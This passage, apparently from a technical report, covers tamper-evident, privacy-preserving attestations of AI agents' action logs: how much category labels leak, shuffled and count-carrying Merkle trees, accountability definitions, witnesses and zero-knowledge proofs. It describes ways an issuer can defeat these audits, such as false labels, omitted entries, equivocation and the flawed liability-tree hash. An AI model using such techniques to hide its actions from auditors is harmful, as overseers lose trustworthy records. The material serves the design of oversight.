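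The mix of categories alone can reveal what kind of work an agent does. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five real runs of a coding agent, in which 47% of events were shell commands, 34% file edits and 18% file reads. The runs had no approvals or delegations, which an office agent's log would probably include.

The sequence of steps in a business record can be very distinctive. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2020) examined twelve published logs that list the steps a company took in each case. In eleven of them, more than 62% of cases were unique to a reader who knew only a random selection of points from each case. If the reader also knew the order of the steps, fewer points could be enough to make a case unique. Steps in such logs are usually more specific than "file read", so these percentages are too high for logs that disclose only categories.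 Order still makes entries in those logs more distinctive.

Encryption does not hide an agent's pattern of activity either. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found recognisable signatures of agents' activity in the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. The rows here contain no times, and an issuer should consider this risk before adding them.

More specific labels reveal more. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that looks up normal blood pressure and then asks for low-sodium recipes. A server that sees both requests can infer that the user has high blood pressure. The paper's attack used tool names, arguments and results, and its reconstruction matched the user's request in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Someone who saw only the label "network connection" for both requests could not infer the high blood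 pressure, but might well be able to if the issuer used tool names as categories.

Most of the risk to individual users comes from the arguments and results of tool calls. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four language models try to infer 17 personal attributes of 1,000 invented users from their agents' tool calls. The models were right 26.25% of the time with the tool calls and 17.97% without them. Arguments raised the success rate by 13.18 percentage points over metadata and call order alone, and results raised it by 10.01. Disclosing only categories hides both, so it mainly exposes the operator's activity volumes and procedures.

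### Measuring the leak in bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four kinds of action, each either allowed or blocked, make eight labels. For a log of 1,000 entries, leaving aside the fixed opening and closing entries:

1. Each entry has one of 8 labels, so there are 8^1000 possible sequences. The sequence can carry up to log₂(8^1000) = 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 bits.
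2. If the verifier learns only how many entries have each label, the order no longer counts. Dividing 1,000 entries among 8 labels is like placing 7 dividers in a row of 1,007 positions, which gives C(1007, 7) ≈ 2.04 × 10^17 possibilities.
3. The counts therefore carry at most log₂ C(1007, 7) ≈ 57.5 bits.

The results of claims A and B carry at most one bit each.

Real logs stay well below 3,000 bits because some labels are much more common than others. The label frequencies in the coding runs above give about 1.5 bits per entry, or 1,500 bits for 1,000 entries, though they come from only 38 events. Habits such as running the tests after every edit would lower the figure further.

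Twenty bits are enough to distinguish a million runs, so someone with a list of candidate runs and their totals could often pick out the right one from the counts alone.

### Combining attestations and guessing payloads

Everyone who receives an attestation for run 0417 gets the same root and the same payload commitments. If the issuer opens entry 3 for a customer and entry 5 for an auditor, the two can confirm that the entries come from the same run and combine what they know. Mih's format deliberately gives an event one identifier, whichever fields each reader sees. Fresh salts for each recipient would prevent this matching, but they would also create two roots for one run, which looks the same as cheating.

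Extra predicates over the labels reveal nothing new to someone who has the rows, but they can reveal information if the issuer withholds the rows and signs only the results. If one customer is told there were "at most two blocked actions" and another is told "at least two", together they can conclude that there were exactly two. Testing ten well-chosen limits is enough to determine any count from 0 to 1,000.

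Attestations also reveal more as they accumulate. Hourly checkpoints protect a month-long log against deletion, but they show how busy the agent was each hour. When Duan and colleagues linked each user's traces from four areas (travel, health, shopping and career learning), the success rate rose from 26.25% to 32.77%.

Category labels make payloads easier to guess if their hashes are unsalted. The system in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* records a plain hash of an action's parameters, their size in bytes and, for files, the directory. The paper presents the hash as a convenience for auditors, who can use it to confirm a candidate value exactly, but anyone else with the record can do the same. One of the paper's sample file names is "patient-record-778812". If the path were the only parameter, a reader who knew the naming pattern would have to try at most a million numbers.

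### Coarser categories

Claims A and B need only three labels: "allowed egress", "blocked" and "other", with permitted model calls under "other". If both claims are true of a 1,000-entry log, no entry has the first label and at most two have the second. The number of possible sequences is then:

1 + 1,000 + C(1000, 2) = 500,501

That is about 19 bits. With the original eight labels, the same two results would leave up to 1,605 bits. Anyone can still recompute both claims after the merge, so an issuer should try merging labels first.

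Merging the categories makes the labels harder to audit. An auditor may want to open every process-start entry, because a hidden upload is most likely to be misclassified there, but can no longer tell which entries those are. The issuer can solve this by giving the detailed category its own salted commitment and opening it only for the auditor, as Mih and Farley allow for their hidden fields.

The issuer has to choose the public labels before it builds the tree. If those labels don't identify file writes, a customer who later asks about them won't find the answer in the public rows.

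### Decoy entries

An issuer can obscure a log's length by adding dummy entries with a harmless label such as "other". The dummy entries need a label because unlabelled ones would make claim A impossible to check. They don't change the number of blocked actions or allowed connections, so the results of claims A and B stay the same. If the issuer pads every log to the next power of two, logs of up to 1,024 entries can have only 11 different lengths.

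Padding the log with dummy entries distorts its other uses. Each dummy makes a claim such as "fewer than 5% of actions were blocked" easier to satisfy. If half the entries are dummies, about half of an auditor's random sample is wasted. Each dummy's payload should therefore identify it as padding, and the auditor should be told how many dummies the log contains.

Companies that prove how much they owe their customers face the same problem, because the size of the tree can reveal the number of customers. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) describes padding the tree with fake zero-balance accounts, but Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues list that proposal's padding strategy as flawed and say a 2021 successor fixed it.

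### Shuffled leaves

Neither claim depends on order, so the issuer could shuffle the entries before building the tree and move each entry's true index into its payload. With eight labels, this reduces the leak from 3,000 bits to 57.5. With the three coarse labels and both claims true, the verifier learns only whether there were zero, one or two blocked actions.

A simple way to shuffle the rows is to sort them by payload commitment, which is effectively random because of the salt. Anyone can check that the rows are sorted. Mih similarly sorts the hashes of hidden fields so that a hash's position reveals nothing about the field.

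Shuffling conflicts with committing to the log while the agent runs. The issuer has to wait until the run ends to shuffle the entries, and until then it can drop or rewrite any of them. Earlier checkpoints don't prevent this, because the final shuffled tree no longer begins with the same entries. A customer who holds a root over the first 400 entries in their original order cannot check that all 400 are still there.

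As a compromise, the issuer can seal a tree after every 100 entries and shuffle only within each batch. The verifier then learns ten sets of counts, or at most 10 × log₂ C(107, 7) ≈ 346 bits. If an outsider receives each root as the issuer seals it, the issuer can tamper unnoticed only with the current batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues already build their trees in batches, but shuffling the leaves would not hide the order of their records, because each record has a readable timestamp and sequence number.

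### Keeping sensitive fields out of the log

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* reduces what reaches the log in the first place. It classifies every field of an action into one of three tiers:

- Policy: a rule may need the value and it identifies nobody, so the log receives it as it is.
- Derived: a rule needs part of the value, but the whole would identify someone, so the log receives only a reduced form, called a projection.
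- Payload: no rule needs the value, so it never leaves the customer's environment and only contributes to the hash.

The paper's set of five action types has 19 fields, with 11 in the policy tier, six in the derived tier and two in the payload tier. The eight derived and payload fields never reach the log in their original form. An unclassified field counts as payload, so forgetting to classify one causes a rule to fail but leaks nothing.

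The projections still reveal something:

| Projection | What the log receives | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's domain | The part of an email address after the @ | The organisation, and over time its correspondents |
| Known payee | Yes or no | Whether the payee is on the operator's list |
| Service host | The name of the service called | The subject, if the service is, say, a specialist medical one |
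| Route template | The web path with identifiers removed | The purpose, if the route has only one use |
| Directory | The file's folder without its name | The kind of record |

An early version of the directory projection kept the file's name and replaced only the parts that looked like identifiers. It left "patient-record-778812" intact because the number was embedded in a longer string. The developers now drop the last part of the path, so the projection no longer supports rules about file types. Cleaning up a payload to make a category label could miss identifiers in the same way, so a label from a fixed list is safer.

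The yes-or-no projection would be useful alongside category disclosure. For example, a column for "destination in the EU" would let anyone check the claim "no connection to an address outside the EU" and would reveal at most one more bit per connection. The values in that column could be false, like any other label.

The hash in this design covers the original parameters, so operators can change a field's tier later without breaking old records. But if the log leaves out a value and nobody has kept the parameters, nobody can open the hash in a dispute.

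### Trees that carry counts

Another approach withholds the rows and reveals only a total. It builds on Merkle aggregation, which Crosby and Wallach introduced in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) to make large logs searchable. Each node of the Merkle tree stores a summary of the entries beneath it. In their simplest example, a client flags some events as important, and a node is flagged if either of its children is. A search can then skip any unflagged branch. The summary can also be a maximum, such as the largest bank transaction under a node. They noted that clients could encrypt their events and leave only the summarised attributes readable, which is close to category disclosure.

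For claim B, the summary is the number of blocked actions. Each leaf has a count of 1 if its entry was blocked and 0 if not, and the category and outcome move into the salted commitment. Each node above has a total c and a hash h:

- c = c(left) + c(right)
- h = H(0x01 ‖ c(left) ‖ c(right) ‖ h(left) ‖ h(right))

In the example run, entries 4 and 6 each have a count of 1. Nodes R and S therefore each have a total of 1, U has 2, T has 0, and the root has 2. The issuer signs the root's hash and total and discloses nothing else. A second counter for allowed egress would cover claim A.

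The verifier cannot recompute this total because it has no rows to add up, and the root hash does not reveal how many blocked actions the log contains. The signature still makes the issuer answerable for the total, but anyone who wants to check it has to ask for openings.

Suppose the issuer wants to claim "at most one blocked action" and passes a total of 1 up from U instead of 2. An auditor then asks it to open entry 4. The issuer reveals the entry and supplies the totals and hashes of L5, S and T, and the auditor adds up the path:

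1. Entry 4 was blocked, so its count is 1. L5 has 0, so R has 1.
2. S has 1, so U has 2.
3. T has 0, so the root has 2, but the issuer signed 1.

The issuer could lie again and give S a total of 0. The sum would then be 1, but the hash of U covers the original total of S, so the rebuilt root would not match. Opening any of entries 4 to 7 exposes the false sum, but opening one of entries 0 to 3 does not, because their paths include U only as a single sealed node.

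A careful issuer would put the lie in a leaf. If it gives entry 6 a count of 0, every sum in the tree adds up, and only opening entry 6 reveals the lie. A count tree is therefore as hard to check by random sampling as a list with one false label.

Each opening also leaks partial totals. From the path for entry 4, the auditor learns that entries 0 to 3 and entry 5 were not blocked, and that exactly one of entries 6 and 7 was. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes the same leak in trees that cryptocurrency exchanges use to prove how much they owe. It also points out that an auditor must recheck every customer's path to verify the whole sum. Hiding the partial totals as well requires zero-knowledge techniques.

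People outside the operator usually don't know about a blocked action, so an agent's log has no natural checkers. Exchanges have customers who know their own balances and want to see them included, but Mohamed and Karame warn that an exchange could still predict who will check, or pay a customer not to.

For a finished run, shuffled rows with three coarse labels are better. When both claims are true, the rows and the count tree's root both reveal the number of blocked actions, apart from the log's length. Anyone can also recompute the result from the rows. The count tree is worth considering for long runs because it hides the order of the entries and still lets the issuer commit as the agent works.

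### The flaw in early liability trees

The node hash above includes the two children's totals separately. Chalkias and colleagues state that the hash is safe if it covers both totals, but not if it covers only their sum. Crosby and Wallach's construction already met this condition, but the liability tree that Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2014 did not.

Suppose the node hash were instead H(0x01 ‖ c(left) + c(right) ‖ h(left) ‖ h(right)) and the issuer again gave U a total of 1. When an auditor opens entry 4, R has a total of 1 and the issuer reports 0 for S, so the sum is 1 and the hash matches. When a different auditor opens entry 6, S has a total of 1 and the issuer reports 0 for R, so the sum is again 1 and the same hash matches. The two auditors would discover the fraud only by comparing their proofs.

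*Security Analysis of Summa's Proof of Solvency Protocol* describes the general attack, in which the prover gives each node the larger of its children's totals instead of their sum. In an exchange's tree, this could reduce the reported debt to the largest single balance. In an agent's log, where each entry counts as 0 or 1, a run with 500 blocked actions could have a root total of 1. Every path would still pass when checked alone.

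*Breaking the binding* (Hu, Zhang and Guo, 2019) presents attacks on this approach to proving liabilities, but the mistake has persisted. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reports that several high-profile exchanges implemented their proofs incorrectly, in some cases by feeding the wrong inputs into the tree. Summa, a proof-of-solvency project, started with the safe hash and later switched to the broken one. A developer can test for the flaw by building the example tree with a root total of 1, opening entries 4 and 6 with the false sibling totals, and confirming that the verifier rejects at least one of them.

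## Holding an issuer to a false attestation

Under category disclosure, an issuer can still sign "at most one blocked action" over a log that contains two. The scheme relies on accountability, meaning that a false attestation leaves evidence that identifies its signer, and nobody can produce such evidence against an honest signer.

### The formal definition

Many protocols depend on a partly trusted party, such as a notary or an election authority. In *Accountability*, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) found no general way to assess how well a protocol holds such a party to account, so they proposed a definition. They tested it on protocols for signing contracts, voting and auctions, found one of these protocols unusable in practice, and fixed it.

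The definition uses four terms:

- A run is one execution of the protocol, including everything that every party did.
- The goal is a property that every run should have. Here, it is that every signed result is true.
- The judge, J, is a fixed procedure that reads the evidence and may state a verdict.
- A verdict, ψ, is built from statements of the form dis(X), meaning that party X broke the protocol. "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) join these statements.

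J provides accountability for the goal if two conditions hold in every run r, apart from a negligible chance of something like a lucky guess at a private key:

1. Fairness: if J states ψ in r, then ψ is true of r.
2. Identification: if r violates the goal, J states a verdict that implies dis(issuer).

A judge that never blames anyone is fair but identifies no violators, and one that always blames the issuer is unfair. In the general definition, the protocol's designers list which parties J must be able to blame for each kind of violation. "Honest" means only that a party followed the protocol, so an issuer whose software miscounted the blocked actions is not honest in this sense, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

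A verdict can be weaker than dis(issuer). In *AUC* (2022), Graf, Küsters and Rausch reserve the term "individual accountability" for verdicts in which every named party misbehaved. A verdict such as dis(A) ∨ dis(B) shows only that at least one of A and B misbehaved. A verifier can reach only this weaker kind of verdict when the rows do not match the signed root, because either the issuer or someone who handled the file could have caused the mismatch.

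The usual alternative to accountability is to prevent the violation. With a zero-knowledge proof of claim B, for example, an issuer whose log contained three blocked actions could not feasibly produce a valid proof of "at most two". This protection depends on its assumptions continuing to hold. Accountability allows the violation and relies on detecting and penalizing it, often with weaker assumptions and simpler parts. Graf and colleagues give the example of a modified version of Hyperledger Fabric, a shared ledger used by companies. It can identify whoever makes the ledger inconsistent without assuming that any participant is honest. A system can also use both, with accountability as a backup in case the preventive assumptions fail.

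### The evidence in four cases

A public judge uses only evidence that anyone can obtain, a local judge also uses one participant's private data, and a mandated judge is an outside auditor to whom the parties hand evidence. False attestations differ in which of these judges can convict the signer:

| Falsehood | Evidence | Who holds it | When it appears | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | The signed message and its rows | Every recipient | On delivery | Public |
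| False label | The signed message, the entry's row with an inclusion proof, and its opening | The issuer, until it opens the entry | When someone compels an opening | Usually mandated |
| Omitted entry | The signed message, its rows and an independent record | The writer of the independent record | When someone compares the two | Local or mandated |
| Equivocation | Two signed messages with different roots for one run | Two recipients, with one message each | When they compare messages | Public, once both are published |

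**A wrong result.** The attestation alone convicts the issuer, because the rows give one answer and the signed message gives another. To see why this is fair, suppose an honest issuer signed the correct result for rows R. To frame it, someone would need different rows, R′, that give another result under the same root:

1. The signed entry count fixes the number of rows, so both trees have the same shape.
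2. R and R′ differ somewhere, so at least one leaf has different inputs in the two trees.
3. The roots are equal. Somewhere on the path from that leaf to the root, different inputs must therefore have produced the same hash.
4. This is a SHA-256 collision, which nobody knows a practical way to find.

Anyone trying to frame the issuer would otherwise have to forge its signature. The argument also requires the signed message to have a single meaning, because a judge whose software misread a duplicate field could convict an honest issuer.

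If the issuer publishes only a total, as with a tree that carries counts, the attestation alone no longer convicts it.

Suppose entry 5 records an allowed upload, but the issuer labels it a file read. Once the issuer opens the entry, the published classification rules classify its payload as "network connection", not "file read". The issuer cannot claim that the auditor invented the payload, because no other payload and salt will match the commitment.

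Publishing the opening would reveal the payload, which may contain a customer's data, so an auditor or a court will usually act as the judge.

**An omitted entry.** If an outside proxy recorded a successful connection during run 0417 and no row accounts for it, either the log or the proxy's record is wrong. The fair verdict is therefore dis(issuer) ∨ dis(proxy). A signed receipt from the server that received the connection would strengthen this to:

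dis(issuer) ∨ ( dis(proxy) ∧ dis(server) )

To believe the issuer, a court would then have to believe that both the other parties had produced false records.

A receipt signed by the log's own keeper is better still. *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes a registry that keeps a public append-only log for each agent, and recommends that the registry sign a receipt whenever it accepts an event. If the event never appears under a later checkpoint, the holder can publish the receipt as evidence of omission. The registry signed both the receipt and the checkpoint, so nobody has to trust an outside record.

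With category disclosure, the log's keeper could sign a receipt containing the run identifier, the entry's index and its leaf hash, and might give it to a person who has just approved an action. If the final rows have a different leaf at that index, the approver can use the receipt to prove that the log's keeper is at fault. Showing that an entry never appears also requires a deadline, which for a single run could be the signing of the final root.

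Receipts have two limitations. A registry that refuses an event issues no receipt, and according to the draft, nothing can prevent such refusals. A receipt must also reach someone with a reason to use it. If the operator's own agent is the only holder, the operator can delete the receipt along with the entry.

An issuer **equivocates** if it signs different roots for the same run, for example by sending one root for run 0417 to a customer and another to a regulator. Each attestation can pass all seven verification steps, but anyone who has both can use the two signatures to prove the equivocation, without any payload or outside record.

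This is fair only if the rules limit each run to one root. An honest issuer may need to correct a mistake. The corrected attestation should name the one it replaces, and the issuer should send the correction to everyone who received the original.

### When nobody compels an opening

The scheme is weakest against false labels, because the issuer holds the salts and can refuse to open entry 5. The judge then sees the same evidence whether the issuer is hiding an upload or has lost its salts in a disk failure. A fair judge cannot declare the label false, so the scheme fails the identification condition in this case.

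The remedy is to make the protocol require the issuer to open entries. If a contract gives the issuer ten days to open any entry an agreed auditor selects, a refusal is a breach, whatever the payload contained. The contract should also specify what happens if the issuer loses the salts. Without such a contract, a customer may have to persuade a court to order the opening, which is hard when the only evidence is a row labelled "file read".

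Even with a contract, proving that someone failed to act is harder than proving that they signed two conflicting messages. The issuer can say that the request never arrived or that its answer was lost. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) describes the same difference in blockchain networks, where conflicting outputs can directly identify the computers responsible, but blaming a computer for inaction requires assumptions about how long messages can take. For an attestation, the practical solution is to send requests and answers through a third party that records when each arrives.

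A judge should also treat destroyed evidence as a source of uncertainty, as *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) does for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages, and a recorder seals them in batches under published Merkle roots. The system then estimates each participant's responsibility for an accident on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone deletes a sealed message, its hash remains under the root, so the system reports the message as missing and gives a range of responsibility instead of a single figure. In 450 tests with deleted evidence, the range always contained the true value.

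The equivalent here is an entry whose salt is gone. The row still shows that the entry exists and the issuer's label for it, so an auditor should report claim A as undetermined if the missing payload could have been an upload.

Random audits deter a false label only if the penalty makes up for the low chance of finding it. Suppose the label gains the issuer g, an audit finds it with probability d, and the penalty is F. Cheating loses money on average only if:

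d × F > g

If one label among 10,000 entries is false, opening 300 entries gives a detection probability of d = 0.03, so the penalty must exceed 33 times the gain to deter the issuer. Opening 3,000 entries reduces the required penalty to a little over three times the gain, but exposes ten times as many payloads.

### Witnesses, checkpoints and old copies

An issuer that rewrites the log after signing it cannot change the signed roots that others already hold. A customer who kept one of these checkpoints can recompute the root from the rows disclosed later and compare the two. If they differ, the issuer has signed two incompatible histories.

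Any old export with a signed root works the same way, so customers should keep attestations after checking them. Old copies also expose backdating, because if an issuer fabricates March's log in June, no outsider will have a copy of its root from before June.

Copies held by separate customers help only if the customers compare them. A witness, a party independent of whoever keeps the log, makes that comparison routine. In the Agent Record draft, a witness repeats these steps:

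1. It fetches the registry's latest checkpoint and checks the signature.
2. It checks a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree extends the last one it saw.
3. It signs the new root and publishes its signature where the registry cannot write.

The registry in the draft's reference deployment issues a checkpoint every five minutes. It could show different histories to two audiences only if it used separate witnesses who never compared checkpoints, or witnesses who were willing to lie.

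Reviewers found faults in the draft's reference software that other implementers could easily repeat. A witness's first signature is not evidence of continuity, because the witness has no earlier root to compare. Renaming the log or deleting the witness's stored data makes its next signature a first signature again, so verifiers must not count first signatures as confirmation. When a witness refuses to sign a root, its record of the refusal includes that root, and software can wrongly count the record as support. By August 2026, the registry served more than 600 agents, but nobody outside the project had rebuilt the verifier from the draft's text.

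Issuers could also publish their roots on a shared bulletin board. In *Accountable Bulletin Boards*, Graf, Küsters and colleagues built one on a variant of Hyperledger Fabric. They proved that if the board ever shows readers inconsistent histories, anyone can obtain evidence against at least one culprit, even if every operator is dishonest. The underlying ledger accepts up to 500 items per second, enough for 1.8 million issuers to publish one root each per hour.

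None of this protects entries that the issuer has not yet committed to. Du and Chen's guarantees likewise cover only deletions from sealed batches. They treat deletion from an open batch as a compromise of the live recorder, which shorter batches and copies of the recorder can limit but not rule out. Run 0417 has a single root, signed at the end, so all twelve minutes of entries sit in one open batch until then.

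### What Certificate Transparency can and cannot prove

Certificate Transparency is the largest working example of this approach. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' keys, and monitors search the public logs for false certificates. A browser accepts a certificate only if the operators of two logs have signed promises to add it, typically within 24 hours.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) uses the automated prover Tamarin to test whether Certificate Transparency identifies everyone responsible for a false certificate and blames nobody else. In its model, authorities, logs and monitors can be corrupt, but the cryptography, including the Merkle proofs, is perfect. The paper compares plain Certificate Transparency with two extensions: auditing, in which browsers send a monitor the certificates and promises they received, and gossip,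 in which browsers share only the signed roots.

| Version | Parties that must be honest | Identifies a corrupt authority | Identifies a corrupt log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Monitor and logs | Yes | Not applicable |
| Plain | Monitor | No | No |
| Auditing | Monitor | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip | Monitor | No | Yes |

Plain Certificate Transparency fails without honest logs because a corrupt log can issue a promise to include a false certificate and then hide it from the monitor. Auditing solves this because the browser gives the monitor the certificate. With gossip, the monitor can prove that the log was inconsistent but has no certificate to inspect. A corrupt log can also cause an alarm by hiding a good certificate, so the alarm does not show that the authority did anything wrong.

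The same limit applies to customers who keep only the root of an attestation. They can prove equivocation by comparing roots, but they need the rows to show that a signed result was false.

Treitz and Künnemann also found that an attacker could frame an honest log if the monitor's connection to it were not authenticated. The attacker replays an answer from before the log added the certificate, which makes the log appear to have broken its promise. A complaint about a missing entry should therefore rest on an answer the issuer has signed and dated.

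A corrupt monitor can receive a false certificate and not report it. Nobody else can tell this from a certificate that never arrived, so Treitz and Künnemann added a signed receipt from the monitor to the browser. With receipts, the responsible parties can still be identified even if authorities, logs and monitors are all corrupt. The receipt mechanism is only sketched, but an auditor of agent logs could similarly sign a receipt for every opening it receives, so that it could not later deny having seen a false label.

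The proved guarantees are stronger than what most people's browsers provide. Of the major browsers examined, only Chrome is known to use auditing, and it audits only a random selection of certificates from users who opted in. If each false certificate has a chance p of being audited, an attack that uses n of them is caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Users still have to trust the logs for any certificates that nobody audits.

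### Self-attestation and independent custodians

In Emirdag's profile, the operator signs each record, and an independent custodian adds it to an append-only chain and returns a signed receipt. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. According to the draft, "the tamper-evidence guarantees are void" if one organisation does both jobs.

When an operator attests to its own log and discloses only entry categories, anyone can still catch a wrong result from the rows, and any outsider with an earlier root can catch a rewrite. But the operator decides when outsiders first receive a root, and until then it can change anything in the log.

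A custodian helps mainly against rewriting and equivocation. It holds one chain for everyone and cannot forge the operator's signatures. If the custodian alters the chain, anyone with an earlier receipt can detect the change.

It helps much less with omissions. Emirdag argues that a gap in the sequence numbers would reveal a suppressed record, but an operator that drops an action before numbering it leaves no gap. The custodian also rejects any record captured more than five minutes before submission, but the operator supplies the capture time and can falsify it.

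False labels also remain hidden, because the custodian does not need the raw data and may hold only hashes of it. An operator could go further than the draft and deposit its salts and encrypted payloads with the custodian, which could then open an entry when a contract or court required it. The operator could no longer refuse to disclose the entry, but the payloads could then leak from the custodian as well as from the operator.

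The custodian and operator can still collude to fabricate or suppress records, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. Outside witnesses would stop them from rewriting the chain later, but not from agreeing on a false version at the start. Customers should also ask who pays the custodian, because a custodian paid by the operator risks losing a client whenever it reports a problem.

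### Limits of accountability

A thief with the issuer's private key can sign false attestations that look exactly like the issuer's own. Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a key, although they allow its rightful holder to be malicious. If keys can be stolen, a false attestation is no longer fair evidence against the issuer, because a thief may have signed it. An issuer caught lying can also claim that its key was stolen.

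According to the Agent Record draft, the period between a key's theft and its cancellation can be shortened but not eliminated. The draft records cancellations in the witnessed log, so that others can tell which signatures came before them. A contract can then make the issuer, who is best able to prevent a theft, responsible for every attestation witnessed before the cancellation. Emirdag's draft requires operators to keep keys in dedicated security hardware and replace them at least once a year.

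*Accountable Bulletin Boards* warns that accountability may not protect a protocol if the penalties are too small to deter cheating. A company with no assets or reputation can sign a false attestation, collect its payment and close. Some blockchains deal with this by requiring participants to deposit money that they lose if they provably break the rules. A customer could ask for a deposit, insurance or a signature from a larger company. Automatic forfeiture of a deposit would suit wrong results and equivocation because the evidence for them needs no interpretation.

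Two people reading the same classification rules may disagree about how to classify a shell command that uploads a file. Opening the commitment reveals the payload but doesn't settle which reader is right. Du and Chen measured how much such choices matter by changing only the standard of conduct while keeping the facts of each incident fixed, and their findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

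The formal definition does not resolve such disputes because, as *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out, Küsters and colleagues assume that the rules on whom to blame are already given and complete. The issuer can avoid most arguments by writing its classification rules as a program whose output determines the label. The contract should name an arbitrator for cases where the program is plainly wrong.

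Evidence of a false attestation may appear months after the run, when an auditor opens an entry or two customers compare roots. If the agent uploaded a customer list on 3 March and the evidence appears in June, the customer can use it to support a claim for damages but cannot undo the upload. A customer who cannot accept that loss needs a control that blocks the upload, such as a proxy the agent cannot bypass.

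## Choosing between category disclosure, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

Category disclosure shows every recipient the label of every entry. An issuer that finds this too revealing can keep the labels secret and publish a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It can also use trusted hardware, in which a secure processor checks the log and signs the result. Both methods also work for claims about payloads. Neither can detect an action that was never logged, although trusted hardware can help if the recorder runs inside it.

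### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

The prover, here the issuer, has a secret: the outcome of each entry and the random numbers used to commit to it. The statement is claim B, "at most two blocked actions". Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, sets out the three standard guarantees, each of which can fail only with negligible probability:

- If the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
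- If the statement is false, no prover can get it accepted, even by breaking the rules. This is soundness.
- A program without the secret could have produced messages that look just like the real ones. The messages therefore reveal nothing about the secret except that the statement is true. This is zero knowledge.

In most practical systems, soundness also assumes that the prover cannot solve a particular hard mathematical problem.

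### Building a proof for claim B

The construction below assembles standard parts into an illustration. It starts with a Pedersen commitment, which hides a number b behind a random number r:

B = bG + rH

G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover r from rH. The commitment B reveals nothing about b, and the issuer cannot later open B to a different number unless the issuer knows which multiple of G equals H. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, which salted hashes cannot do.

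Each entry gets a commitment to a bit b, which is 1 if the environment blocked the action and 0 otherwise. In the example run, B4 = G + r4H and B5 = r5H.

**The issuer must prove that each bit is 0 or 1.** Otherwise, an issuer with three blocked actions could commit to −1 for another entry and reduce the total to two. B = rH if b is 0, and B − G = rH if b is 1. The issuer therefore has to show that it knows r for either B or B − G, without revealing which.

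For a single point X = rH, it can use a Schnorr proof:

1. The prover picks a random number w and sends a = wH.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge e.
3. The prover replies with z = w + er.
4. The verifier checks that zH = a + eX.

A prover that could answer two different challenges for the same a could calculate r from the answers, so it must know r. But anyone who can choose the challenge e in advance can fake a proof by picking z at random and setting a = zH − eX.

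To prove that a value is a bit, the issuer gives a real proof for the point whose r it knows and a fake one for the other. The verifier sends one challenge, and the challenges in the two proofs must add up to it. The issuer can choose only one of these two challenges in advance, so at least one proof must be real, but the verifier cannot tell which.

To let anyone check the proof later, the issuer replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of the first messages and the full statement. The hash should also cover the root and run identifier, so that nobody can reuse the proof for another run.

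**Link each bit to its leaf.** The category and outcome move into the salted payload commitment C, and the leaf becomes:

L = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ index ‖ B ‖ C)

The issuer gives the verifier B and C for every entry, and the verifier rebuilds the root from them. The issuer can still commit to 0 for a blocked action and, as with a false label, only opening the entry would reveal this.

**Prove that the sum is at most two.** Anyone can add up the commitments:

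B0 + B1 + … + B7 = sG + rH

Here s is the number of blocked actions and r is the sum of the issuer's random numbers. The issuer then uses the same method to prove that s is 0, 1 or 2, but with three points instead of two: the total, the total minus G, and the total minus 2G. For run 0417, the real proof is the one for the total minus 2G. The verifier learns that there are eight entries and at most two blocked actions, but not the exact number of blocked actions or which entries record them. Claim A needs another commitment for each entry, to a bit that marks allowed egress, and a proof that those bits add up to zero.

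Gopalakrishna tested a bit-by-bit proof of this kind by committing to 2 instead of 0 or 1 and making 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof, all of which failed. Gopalakrishna rightly calls this a check on the software, since the security comes from the mathematics.

A separate proof for every bit takes up a lot of space. Bulletproofs, a system for proving that hidden numbers lie in a range, can cover all the bits with one short proof. In Gopalakrishna's implementation, a proof for N bits takes 32 × (9 + 2 log₂ N) bytes, where N is a power of two. A log of 10,000 entries needs N = 16,384, so its proof takes 1,184 bytes.

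The same implementation took 173 ms to prove and 13.7 ms to verify ranges totalling 1,024 bits. Multiplying these times by sixteen gives estimates of about three seconds to prove claim B and a quarter of a second to verify it. The proof is more private than category disclosure but uses more bandwidth, because the verifier also needs 64 bytes of commitments per entry, or 640 KB in total, which is nearly twice the 340 KB of category disclosure.

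### Proving the claim over an existing SHA-256 tree

That construction works only if the issuer puts Pedersen commitments in the leaves from the start. If the log already has ordinary leaves, or the issuer wants to disclose only the root and a proof, the issuer has to prove that it hashed the whole tree correctly.

General proof systems express such a calculation as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of equations called constraints. SHA-256 is expensive in this form because it shuffles individual bits, while the equations work on large numbers. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, puts it at about 25,000 constraints per hash. Rebuilding a tree of 10,000 entries takes about 30,000 SHA-256 compressions, so the circuit needs:

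30,000 × 25,000 = 7.5 × 10⁸ constraints

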